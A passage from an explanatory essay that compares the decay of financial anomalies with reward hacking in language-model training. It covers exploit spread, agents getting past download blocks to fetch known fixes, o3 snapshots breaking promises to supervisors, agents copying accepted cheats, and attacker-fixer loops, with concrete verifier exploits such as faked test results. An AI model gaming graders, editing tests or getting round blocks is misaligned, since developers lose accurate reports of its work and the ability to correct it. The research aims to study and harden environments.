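Before the pilot, the anomalies earned about the same in both groups. During it, they earned an average of 0.51% a month in the ordinary stocks and −0.14% in the pilot stocks. After adjusting for the small earlier difference, Chu and colleagues estimate that the pilot reduced returns by 0.72 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.40 to 1.04. Nearly all of the reduction came from the shares that the strategies sell short, where the uptick rule would have kept prices too high. Overfitting cannot easily explain the gap, because the study compared the same anomalies in both groups over the same months.

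The timing also fits. In the first two months of the pilot, the shares that the strategies sell short fell 1.3% a month more in the pilot group than in the other group, and short selling in them increased. After that correction, short sellers had less left to earn. In July 2007 the regulator dropped the rule for all stocks, and over the next two years the anomalies earned about zero in the other group as well. Those years included the financial crisis, so returns were very noisy.

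Another possible explanation, which Chu and colleagues consider unlikely but don't rule out completely, is that publicity about the pilot drew traders to the chosen stocks. The pilot stocks on Nasdaq, where the old restriction had been weak, got the same publicity, but their anomalies did not weaken noticeably when the restriction was removed.

The estimate applies mainly to smaller companies. The pilot reduced returns by 0.95 percentage points a month among the smaller half of the stocks and 0.47 among the larger half. When Chu and colleagues weighted companies by market value, they found only a small effect.

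### Crowding and the losses of August 2007

So far c has stayed the same however many traders enter. But when many funds hold the same shares, each faces the risk that the others will sell. In the second week of August 2007, such selling seems to have hit hedge funds that chose shares by computer model, including some of the most consistently profitable in the industry. Press reports put their losses for the month to date at 5% to 30%.

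In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) studied that episode by simulating a strategy that each day buys the previous day's losing shares and sells short the winners. The strategy makes money if the price moves reverse. It earned an average of 1.38% a day before costs in 1995, but only 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Between 1995 and 2007, the assets of hedge funds in two related categories of one database grew to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline in returns partly to competition from these funds, and partly to better trading technology, changes in how the market worked and calmer share prices.

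Lower returns did not drive the money away. According to Khandani and Lo, managers typically borrowed more to keep up the returns their clients expected. In 2007, a fund would have needed long and short positions worth about nine times its capital to match the strategy's 1998 return, up from two times in 1998.

On 7, 8 and 9 August the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, a total of 6.85%. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on the first two of those days, so a general market fall did not cause the losses. With positions totalling nine times capital, the three-day loss would have been about 31%. On 10 August the strategy regained 5.92%, but funds that had cut their positions to limit their losses missed part of the recovery.

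Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised the prices of shares those funds had also shorted. The similar funds lost money on both and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further. The rebound supports this account, since bad news about the companies would probably have affected prices for longer.

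In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that funds had begun to unwind similar portfolios in July. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying shares that others are rushing to sell also appear to have pulled back. Both explanations are tentative, because hedge funds keep their positions secret.

The strategy had shown little sign of strain in August 1998, when Russia's default caused severe losses at funds that traded bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 there was more money in such share-trading strategies, more borrowing, and more firms that traded both bonds and shares, so trouble in one market could force sales in the other.

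The model can include this risk if the required return, c, rises with the amount of capital, K. If c = 42 + 0.6K, for example, entry stops at $20 million, and 54 units of return remain instead of 42. If traders overlook the extra risk, they keep entering until $32 million and earn 42 units on positions that would need to earn about 61 to be worth holding. Khandani and Lo believe that before August 2007 there was little awareness of how crowded these strategies had become.

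### A return that nearly vanished and one that lasted

Returns from the daily reversal strategy nearly disappeared in parts of the market. Among companies in the second-smallest tenth by market value, the average return fell from 2.75% a day in 1995 to 0.09% in 2007. In the smallest tenth, where trading costs and price impact tend to be highest, it fell from 3.57% to 0.57%. These figures are before costs, so a trader might have kept none of the remaining 0.57%.

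Predictors that compare a company's share price with its accounts have kept more of their returns after publication than other predictors. One example is book-to-market, a company's value in its accounts divided by its stock market value. McLean and Pontiff's estimates imply that predictors of this kind earned about 0.53% a month before publication and 0.41% afterwards, a fall of 23%. Returns on the other predictors fell by 53%, although the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant.

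Speed may be part of the reason. The reversal strategy replaces its positions every day, whereas a share can stay cheap relative to the company's accounts for years, so anyone betting on it may have to sit through the kind of losses that Shleifer and Vishny describe. New money can also hide the decay for a while, because buying shares that the strategy already holds pushes up their prices and adds to the strategy's return. In an earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff found some evidence that predictors whose holdings change slowly decay less, but the effect was not statistically significant.

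Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, does not fit this explanation. The holdings of a momentum strategy change as recent prices change, and Jegadeesh and Titman's 1993 paper made the strategy widely known. Yet McLean and Pontiff note that when Jegadeesh and Titman re-examined momentum in 2001, its returns had risen since publication.

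## What training does to a flaw that nobody repairs

Trading on a financial anomaly moves prices, which shrinks the anomaly's return. No such effect reduces the reward for exploiting a fixed verifier, so training can make the exploit steadily more common.

### How quickly an exploit spreads

Suppose a model uses an exploit in a fraction p of its attempts and otherwise makes an honest attempt. Let Δ (delta) be the exploit's reward advantage, its average reward minus that of an honest attempt. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning theory, multiplies the probability of each action (here, an exploit or an honest attempt) by a factor that grows exponentially with how much better than average the action scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

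*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the update in logarithms:

log(new probability / old probability) = η × advantage − constant

Here η (eta) is the step size, which controls how far each update moves the model. The constant is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for honest attempts from the equation for the exploit. The log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by ηΔ at every step.

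Suppose the exploit always earns a reward of 1, while honest attempts succeed half the time and don't improve. Then Δ is 0.5, and with η = 0.2 the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step. The table starts from p = 0.1%.

| Step | Attempts that use the exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 23 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 46 | 9% | 0.55 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 92 | 91% | 0.95 |
| 138 | 99.9% | 1.00 |

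The log-odds start at −6.9, so they take about 69 steps to reach zero, which is a probability of 50%, and another 69 to reach 99.9%. Growth slows at the end only because few honest attempts are left to replace. A developer checking the run at step 23 would find the exploit in one attempt in a hundred and almost no change in the average reward. An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, takes only twice as long to reach 50%, or about 138 steps.

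The exception is an exploit with a starting probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that no finite update changes which actions are possible. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training samples the exploit. The formula applies when the average reward of every action is known, but a real run learns only from sampled attempts. With 1,000 attempts per step, a one-in-a-million exploit appears about once every 1,000 steps, and training does not reinforce it until it appears.

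*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method closer to what developers use, which scores each attempt relative to others on the same problem. In its equations, rare behaviour also grows more slowly. If only the exploit earns reward, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the exploit's probability, so they rise about one-sixteenth as fast at p = 0.1% as at 50%.

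### A test with planted exploits

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes close to a direct test of the log-odds model. The company, which sells reinforcement learning tools, trained a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest. It secretly rewarded one word in each run and recorded how long the model took to use that word in half its stories. The last column below shows the average rise in log-odds that those results imply.

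| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

If the simple model were exactly right, the last column would be constant. It is constant for the two most common words, but the rarer words grew more slowly, as Rad and colleagues' equations predict. Sampling probably contributed too, because with 128 stories per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of them turns up about once every five steps. The starting frequencies are also rough. All are multiples of 1/640, so the one for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story. Even so, every word spread, including one with no natural connection to a forest.

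In other runs the model also had to satisfy visible writing rules, and the secret word was "silver". When the model earned the visible reward only by passing every rule, which it almost never managed, it took 38 steps to start using "silver" in half its responses. With seven rules and partial credit, which let the model keep improving by following the rules, it took 77 steps. The team then added a rule against any word containing the letter v, which "silver" breaks. This made the visible reward harder to earn, and the model turned to "silver" more readily.

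These results fit Lyu and colleagues' observation that exploits spread on hard mathematics problems. Δ depends on how well honest attempts do as well as on the exploit's reward. If the model learns the task quickly enough, Δ shrinks before the exploit takes over.

### A flaw that training leaves alone

Training with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers doesn't always make wrong answers more common. According to Rad and colleagues, training drives wrong answers out as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They trained a model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy improved or declined depending on which kind of answer was accepted more often. But their result concerns the average acceptance rate across wrong answers, and a single exploit can be accepted far more often than that. If honest attempts at a problem succeed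 30% of the time, an exploit that always works earns 0.7 more reward on average (Δ = 0.7), however few other wrong answers the verifier accepts.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when the errors are the ordinary gaps in a public test suite. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each.

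Under the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of the 400 training steps and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. The share also stayed flat in a second model family and fell slightly in a third, and it didn't grow in an 800-step run either. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first model that failed the extra tests found that 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed only because of faults in the extra tests.

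The share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed flat, as the log-odds model predicts. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so Δ between them is zero. Training makes both more common at the expense of programs that fail, but the ratio between them doesn't change. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating in the accepted programs.

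It also did little measurable harm. On problems kept out of training, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This result is reassuring only for small models and short runs.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Harm can take longer to appear. The classic evidence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao and colleagues studied reward models. These are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use them as verifiers where no exact check exists. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the team used a second "gold" reward model to stand in for human preferences. They optimised answers against the ordinary reward model and scored them with the gold one.

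The ordinary reward keeps rising under this pressure, while the gold reward rises at first and then falls. The same thing happened without any training when the team generated many answers and kept the one that the ordinary reward model scored highest, so search alone can find the flaws in a fixed reward.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (Formally, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back to its starting level at 7.4 and keeps falling after that. Nothing in the ordinary reward marks the peak, so a developer who watches only that number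 will train past it.

Later work found the same curve in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the formula fitted well. The models learned to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. It is less clear how much extra preference data would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

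### Coding agents that look up the fix

Exploits in agentic coding environments are easier to recognise than a gradual loss of quality. Many environments use real bugs from public software. The environment's developer restores the code to its state before the bug was fixed, asks the model to fix it, and runs tests on the result. The model can often still find the original fix in the project's git version history or on GitHub, where the code is hosted.

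Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that got round the standard protections during the later stages of reinforcement learning. The Qwen team had already removed links to the online copy of the project and other routes to later versions, but the agent reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded the history with other tools.

Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so instead of turning it off, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. In training without this block, the agent learned to retrieve the known fixes as its abilities grew. With the block, the average length of an attempt rose from 50 turns to 130, and the team concluded from its own reading of transcripts that the cheating had effectively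 stopped.

These exploits may have appeared late for either of two reasons. They may have been present at a very low rate from the start, since exponential growth from one in a thousand stays hard to see for dozens of steps. Or the model may first have had to become good enough to carry them out. The Qwen team favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the absence of an exploit early in a run doesn't show that the environment is safe for the whole run, because the model may become able to carry it out later.

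Other teams encountered the same flaw. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B in unrepaired environments and tracked its attempts to read the project's later commits by counting commands that list the full history. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) searched the version history for the correct fix and downloaded the finished source code from GitHub.

When an exploit is easy and the task is hard, the exploit can replace nearly all honest solutions during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models under five wordings of the prompt. By the end, almost all passing submissions were exploits in every case. Most of them manipulated the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Two of the wordings delayed the shift to exploits and made it slightly smaller.

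### From one task to the next

The log-odds model treats an exploit as belonging to a single task, but training on one task changes an AI model's behaviour on others. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in 325 training runs on programming problems, using two sizes of Qwen3 model. They deliberately left one of two flaws open. In some runs the model could supply its own version of the function that tests its program, and in others it could see a few example tests and earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

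They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which half of all attempts used the exploit. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Generating more attempts per problem made onset earlier, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit for training to reinforce. Putting easy problems first also tended to make onset earlier, perhaps because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where few honest successes competed with the exploit.

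To predict when cheating would begin, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how strongly reinforcing an exploit on one problem increases cheating on the rest. The problem with the largest estimated influence was to count the ways to colour a grid. One exploitative answer returned the correct numbers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. In runs with visible example tests, genuine but incorrect attempts that passed the examples were at first more common than obvious hard-coding, but hard-coding came to dominate. Such errors resemble the ones that stayed flat in Zhang's experiment, whereas a model can reuse hard-coding on any problem with visible examples.

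The simulator's predictions of the median onset of cheating were off by 11.3% on average. The team used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that seemed likely to delay cheating. In real training runs, cheating began 96.6% later with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. The flaw remained, but the developer could train for roughly twice as long before the model began to exploit it.

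Exploits can also carry over to different tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) teaches models to cheat on a number puzzle with a known flaw, first through examples and then through reinforcement learning. It then tests them on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. The rate of exploit-like answers rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after the examples and reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

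EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning. The Qwen models it trained learned them very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, possibly because these models tend not to generalise cheating from one coding problem to another.

### Models that learn to follow the grader

Training could also teach a model something more general, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. During training, such a model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its users want, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what models believe about the grader.

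The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader in its documents rewards, its behaviour depends more on the grader than on the users.

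Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, although the increase was clear on only some of them. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance between them changed little. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents.

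They then tested conflicts between honesty and completing a task. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
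| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar change. These results come from a single training run of one model.

Training on exploits also seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the test files. When choosing between two ways of writing Python lists, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. The shift rose less for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

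If this tendency carries over to new environments, exploits may not start out rare there. A model that reasons about how its work will be graded may find a flaw on its first attempt, which would remove most of the delay in the log-odds model. Researchers have also linked learned exploits to wider misbehaviour.

### Reading about exploits

Publishing a financial anomaly attracts traders who help close it. Publishing an exploit can instead teach models to use it, because they train on public text. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a weaker version of this possibility in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote two sets of documents with the help of a language model. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as often cheating for reward, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained an example of cheating.

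The team trained several models further on documents saying either that Claude cheats or that it doesn't, then gave them office-like tasks with an incentive to cut corners. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents saying that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on those saying that it doesn't. The corresponding rates for a version of Claude Haiku were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the documents saying that Claude cheats.

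More blatant cheating stayed rare. When Haiku could overwrite the function that tested its code, it tried to in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% with the set that described cheating. Realistic further training, like that used to turn a raw model into an assistant, brought overwriting back to about zero, although small increases in milder cheating sometimes remained.

In the log-odds model, a higher starting rate reduces the number of training steps needed to reach a given level. With ηΔ = 0.1, starting at 9.1% instead of 4.7% saves about 7 steps, and starting at 0.09% instead of 0.02% saves about 15. These savings are modest given the amount of text used, which was about 150 million tokens (word fragments) in the set that described cheating. But the documents contained no working exploit. Text that includes one could matter more, because it could lead the model to sample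 an exploit it would otherwise never have sampled.

### Copying from other agents

Models can also learn an exploit from their context, without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games that contained a planted exploit. They often needed several games to find it, but an agent that had used it once almost always used it again in the same session. Two of the five models tested never cheated in this setting.

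*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of copying between agents, covering 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

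When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one line given only to the teams, which told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

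Models varied in how easily they followed a teammate's example.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it was shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude Opus copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

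An accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that it is allowed or by showing them how. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code on display was identical. In another experiment, rejecting cheats was not enough to stop agents who could still read them from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat.

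Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

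These experiments are an extreme case. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, so cheating had the largest possible advantage, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

The models' weights stayed fixed, which limited how long the habit lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The effect could last longer if a developer trained the next model on the accepted submissions, because that model would then start with a higher p.

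## Repairing environments by repeated attack and patch

An exploit keeps spreading in training as long as it earns reward, so the environment's maintainers have to find and patch it. One patch is rarely enough, because a task often has several flaws. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to set up display software so that a certain command reports three screen resolutions. Attackers passed the verifier in three unrelated ways, using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake version of the command, so a patch against one leaves the other two open.

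Several teams have therefore automated the work, using language models to attack an environment, patch it and attack it again. Measuring the attack success rate after each round produces a decay curve, similar to the one finance researchers get by tracking an anomaly's return after publication.

### How the loop works

One model, the attacker, receives the task and an instruction to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, studies the attack and changes the environment to block it. A third model, the solver, then tries to complete the task honestly. If the solver passes, the patch stays and the attacker starts again on the patched version. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong. The loop ends when the attacker fails several times in a row or the loop reaches its round limit.

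The solver matters because the easiest way to stop every exploit is to reject every solution.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add a step before the first round, moving the verifier to a separate workspace and copying across only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The agent can then no longer tamper directly with the tests or the programs that run them. Within the loop, the attacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it.

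Each patch must pass three checks. First, a reviewing model looks for tests that the fixer removed or weakened. The loop then replays honest solutions collected earlier. Finally, the solver makes a fresh attempt without seeing the reference solution or the verifier, which can catch problems that the replay misses. In an image-classification task, one patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but a new honest program depended on a file that the patch no longer copied. The fixer added it to the list of files to copy, and the next version passed.

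The attacks changed from round to round in a task that asks an agent to write a graphics processor (GPU) program for averaging a large array of numbers. The program must give correct answers and run faster than a reference program. The attacker first overwrote the saved correct answers, then read them, then altered the reference program. After the fixer blocked all three attacks, the attacker's program gave correct answers during the verifier's correctness check and wrong ones that were quicker to compute during its speed test. The fixer then made the verifier check the timed answers too. Because every timed run used the same input, the attacker computed one correct answer and reused it. The fifth patch supplied a new input for each run, and the next three attacks failed.

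### Fifteen rounds on Terminal-Bench

Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents type commands into a computer terminal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop. The team then froze the environments at several stages and had stronger models attack them, with three attempts per task, or 306 at each stage. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned the reward and another model judged it to be an exploit.

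The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model attacked without hints, with descriptions of eight published exploits, or with access to the verifier's code. In a separate test, it tried to solve the tasks honestly.

| Stage | Success without hints | Success with published exploits | Success when it can read the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
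| Grading isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Without hints, the success rate fell by 57.8 percentage points. Isolation, which came before the loop had patched anything, accounts for 39.8 of those points, or 69%.

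That share depends partly on the order of the steps. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without isolating the grading, 15 rounds brought the rate down to 33.3%, which is 63% of the total fall. Isolation and patching evidently close many of the same flaws, so whichever comes first accounts for most of the fall. But isolation lowered the rate slightly more in one step than patching did in 15 rounds. The share also varies between attackers. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded 23.2% of the time at the start, isolation accounts for 22% of the fall.

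Isolation did little against an attacker that could read the verifier, accounting for only 3.2 of the 36.2 points by which that rate fell, or 9%. Isolation stops an agent from changing the checks, but the checks may still accept a wrong answer, and an attacker that can read them can work out which wrong answers will pass.

### Why the curve flattens

The first two rounds reduced the success rate without hints by about 6 points each, and the next three by under 2 points each. Over the last ten rounds it fell by one point in total, from 40 successful attempts to 37, which could easily be chance.

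The evidence suggests that the curve flattened because the attacker in the loop stopped finding flaws that a stronger attacker could still exploit, rather than because few flaws remained. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 still succeeded in 193 of its 306 attempts when it could read the verifier, so many flaws remained. In another run on the same tasks, Zeng and colleagues did not let Luna read the verifier during the loop, and the curve for Opus 5 without hints levelled off at about 25% instead of 12%. The level of the plateau therefore depended on what Luna could find. The loop also normally stops work on a task once Luna fails three attacks in a row, which leaves fewer tasks for the later rounds to improve.

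At the end, the rate for an attacker that can read the verifier was still falling by about 0.8 points a round. At that pace it would take about 80 more rounds to reach zero, and the decline was slowing.

A model in training normally cannot read the verifier, so the attack without hints is closer to its situation. But 12.1% is a high rate for training, where even an exploit that first appears in one in a thousand attempts can become dominant. After the last round, Opus 5 found an exploit without hints on 17.6% of the tasks within three attempts. A training run may make many more attempts, although the model in training is not told to cheat.

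The loop helped less on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. On 155 of these, Opus 5's success without hints fell from 90.1% to 62.8% after isolation and to 35.1% by the end.

### Published exploits fall furthest

The success rate of attacks guided by published exploits fell from 95.4% to 5.2%, the largest drop of the three, even though the loop never received descriptions of those exploits. All eight exploits tamper with something the verifier runs or relies on, such as a system program or the test script, and isolation puts most of these out of the agent's reach. When Zeng and colleagues left out isolation, these attacks still succeeded 82.0% of the time after 15 rounds.

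Zhong and colleagues had earlier tested the same eight exploits on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their loop patched the environments without first isolating the grading in this way, and the exploits' success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but Zeng and colleagues' ablation suggests that isolation explains much of the difference in results.

After isolation, Opus 5 did worse when given the published exploits than without them (18.3% compared with 30.1%), probably because they pointed it towards routes that no longer worked. So a maintainer who tests a repaired environment only with known exploits will overestimate how secure it is.

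### One repair or many

Repeated rounds may help simply because they collect more attacks. To test this, Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated environment and gave them all to the fixer for a single repair.

| Method | Success without hints | Success when it can read the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair, with checks on the patch | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
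| Single repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The paper compares the 63.1% with the 72.5%, but that single repair skipped the checks that protect honest solutions. When both methods use the same checks, the gap is 20 points, about twice as large.

The loop also cost six times as much, at about $1.45 a task compared with $0.24, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. But attacks collected in advance also cannot reveal flaws in the patch. In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy software Astropy, both methods added tests that the agent could not edit. Those tests relied on a comparison function from another library, and the submitted code could still replace that function. The loop's attacker found this in a later round and the fixer removed the dependence, while the single repair left it in place. When Opus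 5 could read the verifier, it beat the single repair's version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

### A curve that went back up

Attack success rates do not always fall steadily. Zhong and colleagues also ran their loop on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks that share one verifier, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer. To measure progress, they collected 49 attacks from each of two stronger models and scored the same attacks against successive versions of the verifier.

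| Version | Success of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success of Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% |
| After round 2 | 2% | 2% |
| After round 5 | 61% | 2% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| After round 13 | 0% | 0% |

The round 5 verifier accepted about 30 of Gemini's 49 submissions, compared with one for the round 2 verifier. The submissions never changed, so the jump at round 5 cannot come from the attacks getting better or luckier.

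The figures in the table are for verifiers that the team edited after the loop ended. The unedited verifier from round 5 blocked all 49 of Gemini's attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. The edit removed two overly strict checks, after which 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed, but so did most of its attacks. At round 5, the loop was therefore stopping these attacks only with checks that also blocked honest solutions. By round 8 it had built other defences, so the attacks still failed after the same edit restored the honest solutions.

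These checks survived because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the reference solution to save time. The task instructions recommend a standard method for loading custom GPU code, but the reference solution never used it and so kept passing after the fixer had blocked it. Without the later edit, the final verifier rejected every honest solution from both models.

Even the edited verifier's 0% attack success rate applies only to attackers that cannot read the verifier. In Zeng and colleagues' own test on 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's attack success rate without hints also reached 0%, but it was still 81.1% when the model could read the verifier.

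### What honest solutions lose

On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues did use a solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, a relative drop of about one-seventh.

One successful solver attempt shows only that at least one honest solution still passes. In a task about debugging a logistic regression (a standard statistical model), the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped attackers from faking a successful result, but it also rejected honest programs that solved a slightly different version of the problem, such as one with a common safeguard against overfitting.

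Most of these solutions still passed with the additional checks that Zeng and colleagues used. In their Terminal-Bench test, honest passes by Opus 5 fell by about 2 points with the checks, but fell to 71.2% without any. Attack success without hints was also lower without checks, at 7.5% compared with 12.1%, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the honest pass rate. Even with the checks, honest passes on SETA fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

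Rejecting honest work also increases the reward advantage, Δ, of any exploits that the patches missed. If an exploit always works and honest attempts pass 76.1% of the time, Δ is 0.24. If the honest pass rate falls to 65.2%, Δ rises to 0.35, and the exploit spreads almost one and a half times as fast in training.

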